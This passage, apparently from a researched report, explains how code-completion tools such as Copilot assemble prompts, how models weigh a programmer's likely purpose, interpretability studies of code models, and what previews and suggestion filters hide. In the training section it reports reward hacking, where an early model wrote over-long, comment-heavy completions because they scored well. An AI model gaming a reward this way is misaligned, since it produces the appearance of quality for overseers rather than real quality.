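The source code alone does not show what a particular request contained. Experiments control many settings, so a company can give different values to different groups of users. Thakkar found that experiments in the early extension could change the size of the matching window and the point where the suffix began. The shared token budget of May 2026 was also introduced as an experiment. To reconstruct a prompt exactly, a programmer would need the software version, the values of these settings, the open files and the recent edits.

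Logs can fill part of this gap. Copilot writes messages to VS Code's Output panel, and users can raise the level of detail. These messages show whether a request was made or failed, but they may not include the whole prompt. VS Code also has a debug view for chat that displays the prompt and reply for each request. For inline suggestions, the surest method is to build the public extension with an added line that prints each request before it is sent. A determined engineer could do this, but it is unrealistic for someone briefly puzzled by a line about tax.

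The editor could make it much easier for users to see what it sent to the model. Microsoft's own tests replay recordings of programming sessions, reconstruct the state of the workspace at each moment and build the prompt from it, so the company can already recreate the context for a past suggestion when it has a recording. A button that showed users this context would need no new research, although the editor would have to keep recent contexts for a while.

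Outsiders can see much less of what happens after the prompt leaves the editor. Pavlichenko and colleagues describe Copilot and its competitors Cursor and Windsurf as closed services whose models are undisclosed or restricted. Outsiders can't download Copilot's model weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt, and can't see everything that happens on the server. Thakkar could not tell whether the early version of Copilot checked for repetitive output on the programmer's machine, on GitHub's server or on both. GitHub's documentation also describes a comparison with public code that can discard a suggestion before anyone sees it, so even a complete record of the prompt would not explain why that suggestion never appeared.

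Outsiders can study how Copilot assembles its prompt, but not its model. Mellum is closer to the reverse. JetBrains has published weights that anyone can download and run, so an outsider can give the model any prompt. However, the models in the product are slightly different, and the program that collected context for training is an internal tool.

A full copy of the prompt is more useful for ruling out causes of a suggestion than for identifying them. If the name `items` appears nowhere in the prompt, the model must have supplied `order.items` from training. If the name does appear, the model may have copied it, or it might have written the same thing anyway.

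The low bar for including snippets makes this worse. The editor may include 60 lines of `pricing.py` only because they share a few words with the current file and no other window in `pricing.py` shares more. A programmer who finds those lines in the prompt might reasonably assume they were chosen for their relevance. Some of the prompt will have had no effect on the completion, and nothing in the text marks which parts.

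Researchers measure the effect of context across many suggestions at once. *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (2025) describes a competition in which teams changed only how they collected context, and the organisers compared the quality of the completions from several models. Nineteen teams entered for Python and eight for Kotlin. A contest like this can show that one method works better on average, but it can't show what caused a particular suggestion, such as a line about tax.

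## How the model turns unfinished code into a guess at the purpose

The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Anything the model infers about the programmer's purpose can affect the completion only through these probabilities, because they are the model's only output.

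### One token at a time

Call the context c and the tokens of the suggestion x₁ to xₙ. The probability of the whole suggestion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it:

```text
P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)
```

In the billing example, the suggestion starts with `pricing.price_with_tax`. Suppose the model writes this as five tokens, with these invented probabilities:

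| Token | `pricing` | `.` | `price` | `_with` | `_tax` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Multiplying them gives about 0.69. Most of the doubt is about the first token, where the main alternative is `item`, the start of `item.price for item in order.items`, which would give a total without tax. Once the model has written `pricing.`, little else can follow, because `pricing.py` contains only one function. The model therefore chooses between the two totals several tokens before it writes the word "tax".

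The formula describes only the order in which the model outputs tokens. While computing the first token, the model may already be computing something about the later ones.

### Filling a gap

A model that reads from left to right can use only what comes before the token it is predicting. With files in their normal order, it would never learn to use the suffix. Fill-in-the-middle training solves this by rearranging the files. The training software cuts a file in two places, which gives a prefix, a middle and a suffix, and then moves the middle to the end:

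```text
original order:  prefix, middle, suffix
training order:  prefix, suffix, middle
```

Special marker tokens show where each part of the code begins and where the middle ends. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it processes the code on both sides before it reaches the middle. The editor's request ends with the marker that opens the middle, and the model generates the missing code from there.

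This kind of training raises P(middle | prefix, suffix), the probability the model gives to the removed text based on the text before and after it. The correct answer is the text the software removed, so nobody has to label a file with its purpose. If phrases like "including tax" often appear after gaps where tax calculations were removed, the model can learn that pattern.

The model must also learn where to stop. GitHub found that newer general-purpose chat models wrote good code from a description but were poor at filling gaps. They inserted text in the wrong place, repeated the code before the gap or overwrote the code after it. GitHub therefore trained a specialised model on synthetic examples of gap-filling.

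### What "intent" means to a training signal

Before that specialised training, GitHub gave its 2025 completion model general training on code in more than 600 programming languages from nearly 10 million repositories. It also included pairs of functions and their written descriptions so that the model would learn "structure, naming, and intent". In those pairs, the intent is written out next to the code, but most unfinished code has no such description.

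The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces suggestions and training reinforces the ones that score well. GitHub rewarded quality, helpfulness and relevance, which it defines to include respect for "the file's intent". Such a score can only measure how well a suggestion fits the surrounding code. An early version of the model learned to write long completions with too many comments because these scored well, a problem known as reward hacking. GitHub then added penalties for unnecessary comments.

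In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025), GitHub explains that it first trained its next edit model on pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests show the finished change but not the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or the moments when the code was best left alone. GitHub therefore recorded editing sessions by employees who volunteered. It then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, to produce the first version that did better than an ordinary language model.

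In this version, the next edit a volunteer made stood in for the programmer's intent. This is reasonable, but the volunteer may have made a mistake or been equally happy with a different edit.

Reinforcement learning then relied even less on records of what programmers wanted. A large reasoning model graded each suggested edit against written criteria, which GitHub kept revising as it found new kinds of unhelpful edit. This allowed training on code for which nobody knew the real next edit. At this stage, "intent" meant the grader's judgement of what would be useful. The grader also favoured edits that are easy to read when displayed in the editor, so readability may partly explain a suggestion's form.

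Training also affects when the model suggests nothing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* notes that the best response is sometimes no edit, because even a correct edit can be unwanted at that moment. For the earlier next edit model, GitHub added more training examples in which the right answer was no edit. In live tests, the May 2025 release made 18.8 percent fewer suggestions than before, and users accepted them at a 23.2 percent higher rate. Multiplying the two changes (0.812 × 1.232) gives about 1, so the number of accepted suggestions probably stayed about the same, and the suggestions the model stopped making were mostly ones users would have rejected.

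If the model shows no suggestion, that is weak evidence that it gave no next step a high probability. An earlier version of the model may have rated one as likely before further training made it withhold the suggestion.

### Prediction as weighing possible purposes

Nothing in this training requires the model to represent a purpose, yet its suggestions often fit one. A useful way to describe the behaviour is to imagine the model weighing the purposes that the programmer might have:

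```text
P(next | context) = sum over purposes of P(next | purpose) × P(purpose | context)
```

Suppose there are two possible purposes in the billing example. The context gives a weight of 0.8 to a total with tax and 0.2 to a total without it. A programmer who wanted tax would write `pricing` next with probability 0.9. One who didn't would write it with probability 0.1, perhaps planning to add a function to `pricing.py` that leaves tax out. The probability of `pricing` is then:

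```text
(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74
```

Each new token also changes the weights. After `pricing`, the weight on a total with tax rises from 0.8 to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, which makes the rest of the line easy to predict. If `item` is the only other option and the programmer types it instead, the weight on a total with tax falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. A few typed characters can therefore change the purpose the tool appears to infer.

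A comment works the same way. If `# total including tax` raised the weight on tax to 0.98, the probability of `pricing` would become about 0.88.

This calculation describes the model's behaviour and does not show that the model stores a purpose. The sum follows from the rules of probability, so it works for any list of purposes that covers every case without overlap. Strictly, P(next | purpose) should also depend on the context, since the same purpose leads to different code in different files. The weights and token probabilities can't be worked out from the result either, because equal weights of 0.5 with token probabilities of 0.98 and 0.5 also give 0.74. A model could also give 0.74 if it had only learned that programmers who import `pricing` tend to use it soon afterwards.

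### When the existing code has bugs

If the model predicts likely text, it should continue a programmer's mistakes as well as their good habits. Programmers rarely intend to write bugs, but a file with several bugs is more likely than most to contain another. Bugs therefore help distinguish what a programmer wants from what is likely to come next.

Early models did badly when the code they were given contained bugs. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, the model behind the original Copilot, reported that subtle bugs in the prompt led it to write worse code than it was capable of, and that the gap grew with the size of the model. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four small models partly written programs to complete. Their first attempts passed the tests for 41.1 to 54.9 percent of the problems when the existing code was clean, and for 0.5 to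 3.1 percent when it contained a potential bug.

Imitation was only part of the reason. In some cases the models' most common completions did not change when the bug appeared, which suggests the models were following a familiar pattern and ignoring what was different about this program. In other cases the completions changed a lot but still failed to work around the bug.

Models also make mistakes that are not in the code they are given. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 bugs from the history of open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code that came before each buggy line. On average, a model wrote the correct line about 151 times and a buggy one about 149 times. Of the buggy lines, 44 percent were identical to the original mistake. In one example, a programmer needed data from `p1` and then `p2` but wrote `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 did the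 same.

The models may have memorised these bugs, since the projects are public, or the bugs may be easy mistakes to make. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. The models it tested had seen fewer bugs than fixes in training, yet they generated the buggy versions more often, whichever versions they had seen. The tendency was strongest for bugs they had seen without the fix, so exposure mattered too. The test may exaggerate the effect, because it used bugs that programmers had written naturally and later noticed.

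Newer models still follow the code around them. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removed security-sensitive code from real projects and asked models to write it again with different context. One task was to read the dimensions of a GIF image. The description did not mention that a dimension could be zero, which would make the program divide by zero. With four kinds of context that lacked a zero check, code from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the ordinary tests but failed on a zero-width image in every run. When the context included a zero check from the code for another image format, GPT-5.4 reproduced it and the result was safe every time.

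The purpose was the same in all these runs, and no sensible programmer would have wanted the crash, but whether the model wrote the check depended on the context. Across the study's tasks, adding one insecure example to the context raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even when the context also contained the right safeguard.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found a larger effect with coding agents, which search a project for themselves. They built 20 pairs of tasks from C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair required the same missing code and differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from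 91 to 42 percent.

Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened this gap, and warning them not to copy bugs narrowed it but did not close it. In a separate test with web applications, the warning also made the agents benefit less from secure examples, so it seems to have reduced copying in general. When asked afterwards to review their insecure code, the agents found the flaw in about 70 percent of cases, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain their mistakes.

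Next edit suggestions can continue code that the programmer has rejected. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the public code of two editors and found that the edit history can include changes the programmer has undone. For example, someone might type an insecure database query and then undo it. The model can then treat the query as a pattern to continue, although the undo was a clear sign that the programmer didn't want it.

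All this fits the weighing view if "purpose" includes writing the same kind of code as the rest of the file, but it fits plain copying equally well. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell the two apart.

### Copying a name and recognising a task

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

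Induction heads could explain much of how models reuse names in code. If the shop's other files contain `order.items`, an induction head can supply `items` the next time the model writes `order.`, without any understanding of orders.

The tax helper is harder to explain. In the snippet from `pricing.py`, `price` is followed once by `_with_tax` and once by a multiplication sign, in `item.price * (1 + TAX_RATE)`, so induction alone would favour both continuations. Induction also does not explain why the model began with `pricing` instead of `item`, the point at which the choice about tax was made.

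Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, studied how a model infers a task from examples, which is closer to inferring a purpose. They gave Gemma-1 2B, a small Google model, lists such as "hot → cold, big → small", where the task is to give opposites. They found internal features (patterns of activity that go with a particular concept) that were active where an example of the task had just been completed, and others that were active just before the model had to perform the task itself.

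Suppressing the features for detecting a task usually weakened only the features for performing that task or a related one. Adding a performing feature to a prompt without examples made the right kind of answer more likely. This is evidence that a model can hold a simple task as an internal state that affects what it writes next. The researchers also argue that induction heads alone cannot explain this ability.

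The study tested simple tasks, such as opposites and translations, and did not test code. A model completing code might work similarly, so that after three lines that each convert a field from one format to another, it detects the task of converting fields and carries it out on the fourth. Even on the study's simple tasks, though, a set of 500 features at particular kinds of position recovered only about 60 percent of the model's performance, and two tasks showed unusually weak links between detecting the task and performing it.

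### Circuits in models of Python

The clearest explanations of code prediction come from models built to be easy to study. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each component had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task, which left a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

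One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections and works in two steps. An early layer detects the opening quote and records whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds that quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit could still do the task when the researchers froze the rest of the model's activity at average values, and disabling the circuit badly damaged performance.

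Another circuit, more closely related to what a programmer is doing, retrieves a variable's type. If `current` starts as a set, the next operation on it may well be `.add`, while for a string it may be `+=`. The model first copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set or string. When the name appears again, the model uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. A programmer would probably describe this as knowing what type `current` is.

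The explanation also predicted a mistake in a third task, deciding how many brackets should close a list. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging over the text so far, so a very long list should weaken the signal. In long nested lists, the model did close too few brackets, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This strongly supports the explanation, because nobody had used this behaviour to develop it.

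Each of these circuits took about a researcher-day to interpret, and the researchers had chosen ones that looked simple. Models of this type also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since applied the approach to single connections in the string circuit, giving them labels such as "Inside double-quoted span". These models are still far simpler than those used in commercial code editors.

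Circuits in ordinary code models are harder to identify. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small group of components was responsible for code models' tendency to write Python when the prompt names no language. When limited to 12 components, their search found a group that clearly did better than random groups of the same size in 1 of 15 combinations of model and language. When limited to 40, it found one in 6 of the 15.

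Both searches used the same models, so the conclusion depended partly on a setting the researchers chose. Interventions were also unreliable. Adding activity associated with another language changed the model's most likely next token to that language in only 9 of 45 cases, and often only at strengths that damaged the output. The researchers advise practitioners to rely on prompting and further training instead.

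### Features for correct and incorrect code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) studied whether the internal activity of Gemma-2 2B, another small Google model, shows that its code is going to be wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. These features are often easier to interpret than the original activity, which tends to mix many concepts together.

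Tahimic and Cheng gave the model short Python exercises, each with a description and three tests. They recorded its activity at the last token before it began each answer, then ran the finished program to see whether it passed. They searched all 26 layers for features that were more active before correct programs or before incorrect ones.

The best feature for predicting incorrect code had an F1 score of 0.821, which combines precision (70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong) and recall (it flagged 98.5% of the wrong programs). The best feature for predicting correct code had an F1 score of 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model detects errors reliably but has no matching signal for correct code, and they suggest using the error feature as an alarm.

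The first result is less impressive than it looks. The model passed only about 30 percent of the exercises, so an alarm that went off every time would have a precision of about 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.82. On another measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, both features scored only around 0.6, so they provide some signal but not enough for a dependable alarm.

Tahimic and Cheng also tried to change the outcome. They added a feature associated with correct code to the model's activity while it worked:

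```text
new activity = old activity + 29 × feature direction
```

This fixed 4.04 percent of the programs that had been wrong and broke 14.66 percent of those that had been right. At a pass rate of 30 percent, that means about 28 programs fixed and 44 broken per 1,000 exercises. The feature has an effect, but keeping it on all the time would make the model worse.

Removing the same feature broke 83.6 percent of the correct programs, while removing an unrelated one broke 19 percent. Tahimic and Cheng take this as evidence that the feature is necessary. But after removal the model often wrote only comments, or nothing, so the feature may matter more for producing code at all than for getting it right.

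The later paper *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built an attribution graph for each line of code, a map of how the model's internal features contributed to one another and to the output. It then trained a classifier to predict from the graph's shape whether the line was correct. Given one wrong line and one right line in Python, the classifier gave the wrong one a higher error score about 80 percent of the time. Methods based on the model's output probabilities did so about 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

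The classifier would still annoy users with false alarms. If it were set to catch 95 percent of the wrong Python lines, it would also flag 78 percent of the right ones. The labels came from GPT-4o instead of from running the code, and a classifier trained on Java did only slightly better than chance on Python.

He and colleagues also describe repairing a search that could loop forever because their model had written `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`. They traced the error to a feature they interpreted as "greedy matching". When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote the correct line. This intervention is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but one example is not enough to estimate how often it would work.

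Both studies are about whether code is correct for a written task, not about intent. In the billing example, a total with tax and a total without it could both be correct Python and pass sensible tests, so a perfect error detector would not show why the model chose one of them.

### From research models to a suggestion in an editor

A programmer cannot yet use any of these methods to find out why the billing line includes tax. The most obvious obstacle is that they all need access to the model's weights or internal activity, and Copilot's model is closed. Open models avoid this problem. Lyu and colleagues give Qwen2.5-Coder as an example of the kind of model behind next edit suggestions, and Kumar and colleagues studied models from the same family.

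Completing real code is also very different from the tasks in these experiments. In the string and bracket experiments, researchers knew the two possible answers in advance and could create as many examples as they needed. A programmer's unfinished file is a single case, with no list of possible purposes. Its context may run to thousands of tokens, while most of these experiments used short prompts.

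Few users would ask for an explanation, and not every token needs one, so the work involved is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. In the billing line, explaining why the model preferred `pricing` to `item` would tell the programmer most of what they want to know. Spending a day of a researcher's time on each circuit is impractical for a service that handles thousands of requests a second, but automated methods could attempt such an explanation. These methods need additional networks trained for the particular model and leave part of its computation unexplained.

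Checking the answer is harder. Suppose a tool reported that a "tax calculation" feature had caused the suggestion. A person or another model would have chosen that name after looking at examples that activate the feature, and the name could be plausible without accurately describing what the feature does. If the name is accurate, suppressing the feature should make the model switch to `item.price`, here and in other files where tax is in question, without changing unrelated suggestions. None of these studies tested a suggestion from a working editor this way.

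## What a preview shows and what it leaves out

The editor shows a preview of the proposed code before a programmer accepts it. The preview requires no access to the model's internals and no extra request. If it were enough to judge a suggestion, most users would need little other explanation.

### From ghost text to an arrow in the margin

Ghost text shows the suggested code where it would be inserted, such as the rest of the billing line after `sum(`. VS Code lets the programmer accept a suggestion one word or one line at a time, which helps when only the beginning is right. Hovering over the suggestion opens a toolbar for stepping through any alternatives Copilot has offered.

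With Copilot's unified model, the editor can show the most relevant part of a long suggestion as soon as it arrives and then reveal the rest. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that users accepted about 10 percent fewer suggestions when Microsoft switched off this staged display in a live test.

Next edit suggestions need more kinds of preview because they can change or delete code. The editor compares the old code with the new and picks one of seven displays: ghost text, an insertion within a line, an insertion of several lines, a deletion, a replaced word, a replaced line or a side-by-side view. In one example, the model replaces the line `cuttlefish` with four lines, one of which is also `cuttlefish`. The editor shows this as two insertions, one above the existing line and one below. The final code is the same, but because the editor picks the form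 of the preview, a user can't infer much from it about what the model wrote.

When a suggested edit is far from the cursor, an arrow in the margin points towards it. Pressing Tab moves the cursor there, and pressing it again accepts the edit. An optional setting hides the edit until the programmer reaches it, so at first the arrow is the only sign of it.

A preview can also leave out part of the result. In another of Microsoft's examples, a programmer is adding a `message` field to a form. The model completes the field and, in the same response, changes a check ten lines below so that the form rejects an empty message. The editor shows the second edit only after the programmer accepts the first. If the programmer saw both at once, they could tell that the model had treated the message as required.

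All these previews show the proposed code and its location, but none shows how the model interpreted the existing code. A programmer can tell from the name `price_with_tax` that the total would include tax, but the ghost text would look the same whether the model had relied on the receipt, the import or the snippet from `pricing.py`.

Next edits are often easier to explain because they follow something the programmer has just done. In an example from VS Code's documentation, a programmer renames the class `Point` to `Point3D`, and Copilot suggests adding a `z` variable and then using it in the distance calculation. The programmer still has to infer the reason for these suggestions, though it seems obvious here.

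### Is it enough to check the result?

A programmer may not care how the tool arrived at a line if they can see that the line is right. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) provide some support for this in *Grounded Copilot*. They watched 20 people, mostly academics, use an early version of Copilot for tasks such as building a chat program. The participants alternated between acceleration mode, in which they knew what they wanted and used Copilot to write it faster, and exploration mode, in which they were unsure how to proceed and used it to find out.

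When accelerating, participants already had an answer in mind, so a preview was enough for them to check a suggestion for the function names or structures they expected. One immediately rejected a loop because they wanted a recursive solution. Another accepted a call to `handshake()`, checked whether that function existed and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()`.

When exploring, participants had no answer in mind to compare with the suggestion. They read the code line by line, ran it or looked up documentation. One participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, and never worked out why the program could not write to it. The mistake was visible in the code, but the participant did not know enough to recognise it. In total, participants spent 249 minutes exploring and 105 minutes accelerating.

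The same preview can therefore be enough for one programmer but not another. The programmer who wrote `price_with_tax` knows whether it accounts for quantity, but a new colleague has to open `pricing.py` to find out.

Checking suggestions also takes time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers doing short tasks with Copilot and asked them to label what they had been doing at each moment. On average, they spent 22.4 percent of the session verifying suggestions and 14 percent writing new functionality. About half had never used Copilot before, and the model was much older than current ones, so these shares may not hold for regular users today.

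Much of the checking happened after the programmer had accepted the code. When participants accepted a suggestion and planned to check it later, the recorded time before acceptance averaged 3.25 seconds, but adding the later checking raised the average to 15.21 seconds. Some waited because they wanted to see the code with syntax colours, which ghost text lacked at the time (VS Code now has a setting for this). Others wanted to see where the suggestions were leading. In one example, Copilot wrote a class line by line and called a method, `self.cost()`, that did not exist yet, so nobody could have judged that line from its preview alone.

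More recent evidence suggests that many people do not check carefully. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 students on an introductory Java course a completion tool that sometimes made deliberately wrong suggestions, such as `count--` where the student needed `count++`. The researchers did not warn the students. Those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also tended to accept more of the wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the students in the same order. A careful student could have accepted many good suggestions and still rejected the planted mistakes, so the correlation suggests that the most frequent accepters were often not reading closely.

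Students' next action came an average of 12.2 seconds after a suggestion appeared. That is long enough to read a single line, but the students may have been thinking about something else. Longer times were associated with slightly fewer failures to spot the wrong suggestions (a correlation of −0.26). Those failures were only weakly linked to how many tests the finished program passed, perhaps because students found some of the mistakes later.

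Users also sometimes reject suggestions without checking them. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal, because pilot studies showed that people who reacted that fast had not considered the suggestion.

### The hidden decision to show a suggestion

Users can check only the suggestions they see. The early Copilot extension often decided against asking the model for one at all. It gave each moment a score between 0 and 1 using logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

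```text
score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))
```

The 11 features included the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, how long ago that was, and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 15 percent, the extension skipped the request.

Brackets had a large effect. An opening round bracket had a weight of 0.932 and a closing one had a weight of −0.999, so replacing a closing bracket with an opening one raised the sum by 1.931 and multiplied the odds by about 6.9. A moment that scored 10 percent after a closing bracket would score about 43 percent after an opening one. PHP also had a higher weight than Python, so the extension could request a suggestion in a PHP file but not at a similar point in a Python file.

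There is a good argument for holding some suggestions back, which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, set out in terms of time. Suppose the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p. If they accept it they may have to edit it, and if they reject it they have to write the code themselves. Assuming that a rejected suggestion doesn't change how long the writing takes, the two expected times are:

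```text
shown:   reading + waiting + p × editing + (1 − p) × writing
hidden:  writing
```

Showing the suggestion saves time only if:

```text
p > (reading + waiting) / (writing − editing)
```

If a line takes 20 seconds to write, and a suggestion for it takes 1 second to appear, 3 to read and 4 to edit after acceptance, the suggestion is worth showing when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 4/16, or 0.25. For a newcomer who needs 10 seconds to read it, the threshold rises to 11/16, or about 0.69.

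The researchers could not predict reading time well, so they used the probability of acceptance alone. They tested this method on records of 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. It could have hidden 25.3 percent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7 percent of those. The drawback is that they had accepted the other 5.3 percent. Programmers accepted 22.5 percent of all the suggestions in the test data, so the method would have hidden about 6 percent of the ones they accepted. GitHub later added a minimal version of the method to Copilot.

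Choosing suggestions by predicted acceptance can also favour short ones, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole of it. The researchers used a model that predicted acceptance to score pieces of the correct solutions to 164 programming problems. The model was given the start of each problem, and the pieces began at the same point but varied in length. When the code already included at least one line of the solution, the model gave its highest score to a piece from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40 of these, that piece was a single token. A short preview may therefore reflect a preference for suggestions that people accept rather than uncertainty about what comes next.

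JetBrains tested a newer version of this approach in its editors. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes two small models that learned from whether users had accepted past suggestions. A trigger decides whether to request a completion, using 120 features such as typing speed. A filter then decides whether to show the result, using a few hundred more features about the context, the model's run and the completion itself. The company compared randomly assigned groups of users with and without each one:

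| Change compared with the control group | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of shown suggestions accepted | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Share explicitly cancelled | −36.7% | −15.5% (n.s.) | −35.0% (n.s.) | −4.5% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6% (n.s.) | −14.0% (n.s.) | −13.9% (n.s.) | −2.4% |
| Users in the test | 278 | 205 | 157 | 3,511 |

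("n.s." means not statistically significant.)

The filter raised the acceptance rate a lot, but a filter can do that just by hiding suggestions that people would have rejected. The share of code written by completion fell in every test, although the filter tests were too small to confirm the drop. Fixed rules, such as one that removed code that would not compile, probably added to the filter's gains. The trigger blocked about 20 percent of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8 percent. Users behaved differently when they saw fewer suggestions, which gave the tool more chances to offer one.

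JetBrains also tried models that read the code itself. On recorded data, these models sometimes blocked more completions while losing less useful code. JetBrains kept them out of the product because of concerns about speed and privacy, so the deployed models rely on measurements of the user and the situation instead of the code.

Other systems depend even more on the user. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a deployed filter that uses only the developer's behaviour, not the prompt or the model's confidence. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and found that the editor version and the developer's record of accepting suggestions were among the best predictors of acceptance. A filter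 based on these findings could show a suggestion to one developer but not to a colleague who pauses at the same point in the same file.

### Why a blank is hard to interpret

Developers in the JetBrains field study wanted to know why a suggestion had appeared at a particular moment. It is harder to ask why one did not appear, because the user may not know that there was anything to show. The possible causes include:

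| What happened | Did the model run? | Did a suggestion exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The user had snoozed suggestions or was on a metered connection | No | No |
| A trigger judged the moment unpromising | No | No |
| The model returned no edit | Yes | No |
| The user typed something that no longer fitted the reply | Yes | Yes |
| A filter hid the suggestion | Yes | Yes |
| The editor suppressed a suggestion the user had already ignored | Perhaps earlier | Yes |

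On one of Microsoft's benchmarks, Copilot's unified model returned no edit 47 percent of the time. Microsoft also stopped ignored ghost text from reappearing as a next edit suggestion. As a result, each user dismissed 22.4 percent fewer suggestions, with no significant change in the number accepted. Users probably benefited, but they had no way to tell that a suggestion was missing.

When no suggestion appears, the user's best response depends on the cause. If the model had no useful edit, a clearer comment might help. If a trigger skipped the request because the user had rejected the previous suggestion, rewriting the comment could waste time.

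VS Code's documentation advises users who see no suggestion to run the Trigger Inline Suggestion command. If a suggestion then appears, the editor may not have requested one before, or the model may have produced no edit on the first request and a useful one on the second.

Mozannar and colleagues recommended a keyboard shortcut for revealing hidden suggestions. An editor could also show a small icon whenever a filter hides one. That would not work for a trigger, because when a trigger skips the request, there is no suggestion to reveal.

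### What alternatives can teach

Alternative suggestions tell users a little more than a single preview does about how the model interprets their code. If one suggestion for the billing line includes tax and the next does not, the programmer learns that the model rated both as plausible.

The early version of Copilot could show up to ten suggestions in a separate pane. Barke and colleagues found that participants used this pane to judge how confident Copilot was. One participant, who was working with an unfamiliar networking library, saw the same method in several suggestions and concluded that it must be right.

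This is reasonable up to a point. If the tool draws each suggestion at random according to the model's probabilities, likely choices should appear more often. But the pane showed only unique suggestions, so if the model wrote the same line nine times and a different line once, the user would see two suggestions that looked equally likely. Repetition also can't show that the code is correct, since a model can make the same mistake many times.

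A short list of suggestions is also weak evidence of what else the model might produce. Suppose the model would include tax 74 percent of the time, as in the earlier billing calculation. Three independent suggestions would all include it about 41 percent of the time (0.74³), so a user could easily conclude that the model would never omit it. With ten suggestions, the chance that all of them include tax falls to about 5 percent.

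However, more suggestions mean more reading. Several participants found the pane overwhelming, and some assumed the first suggestion was the best and only skimmed the rest. One wanted the tool to highlight the differences and give "clues as to why I should pick one over the other". Highlighting the differences would be easy, and in the billing example it would draw attention to the choice about tax, but the programmer still would not know what in the code had made tax more likely.

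### What trial edits can teach

A programmer can also change the code and see whether the suggestion changes. People already do something similar when they reword a comment to get better code. One participant in the 2022 study by Mozannar and colleagues wanted the position of the largest value in a table of correlations but got the value itself. They changed the comment to ask for the two most correlated features, and Copilot wrote code that found the position. In the study, 81 percent of 59 such attempts ended with an accepted suggestion. People can steer the tool this way without learning exactly why the new wording worked, since they often change several things at once.

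Trial edits can also go wrong when people misunderstand what the model receives. Some of Barke and colleagues' participants commented out code, believing this would hide it from Copilot. But Copilot could still read the comments, as the participants knew from using comments to request code.

Random variation is another problem. If the model includes tax 74 percent of the time whatever the receipt says, a programmer who requests one suggestion before editing the receipt and one after will see a difference about 38 percent of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26). In half of those cases the tax will disappear after the edit, just as it would if the receipt had been the cause. A reliable test would need many requests for each version. If the tool always picks the most likely token, this variation mostly disappears, but a real influence may then be too small to change the result. The editor may also reuse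 a stored suggestion, and then the programmer has not tested the change.

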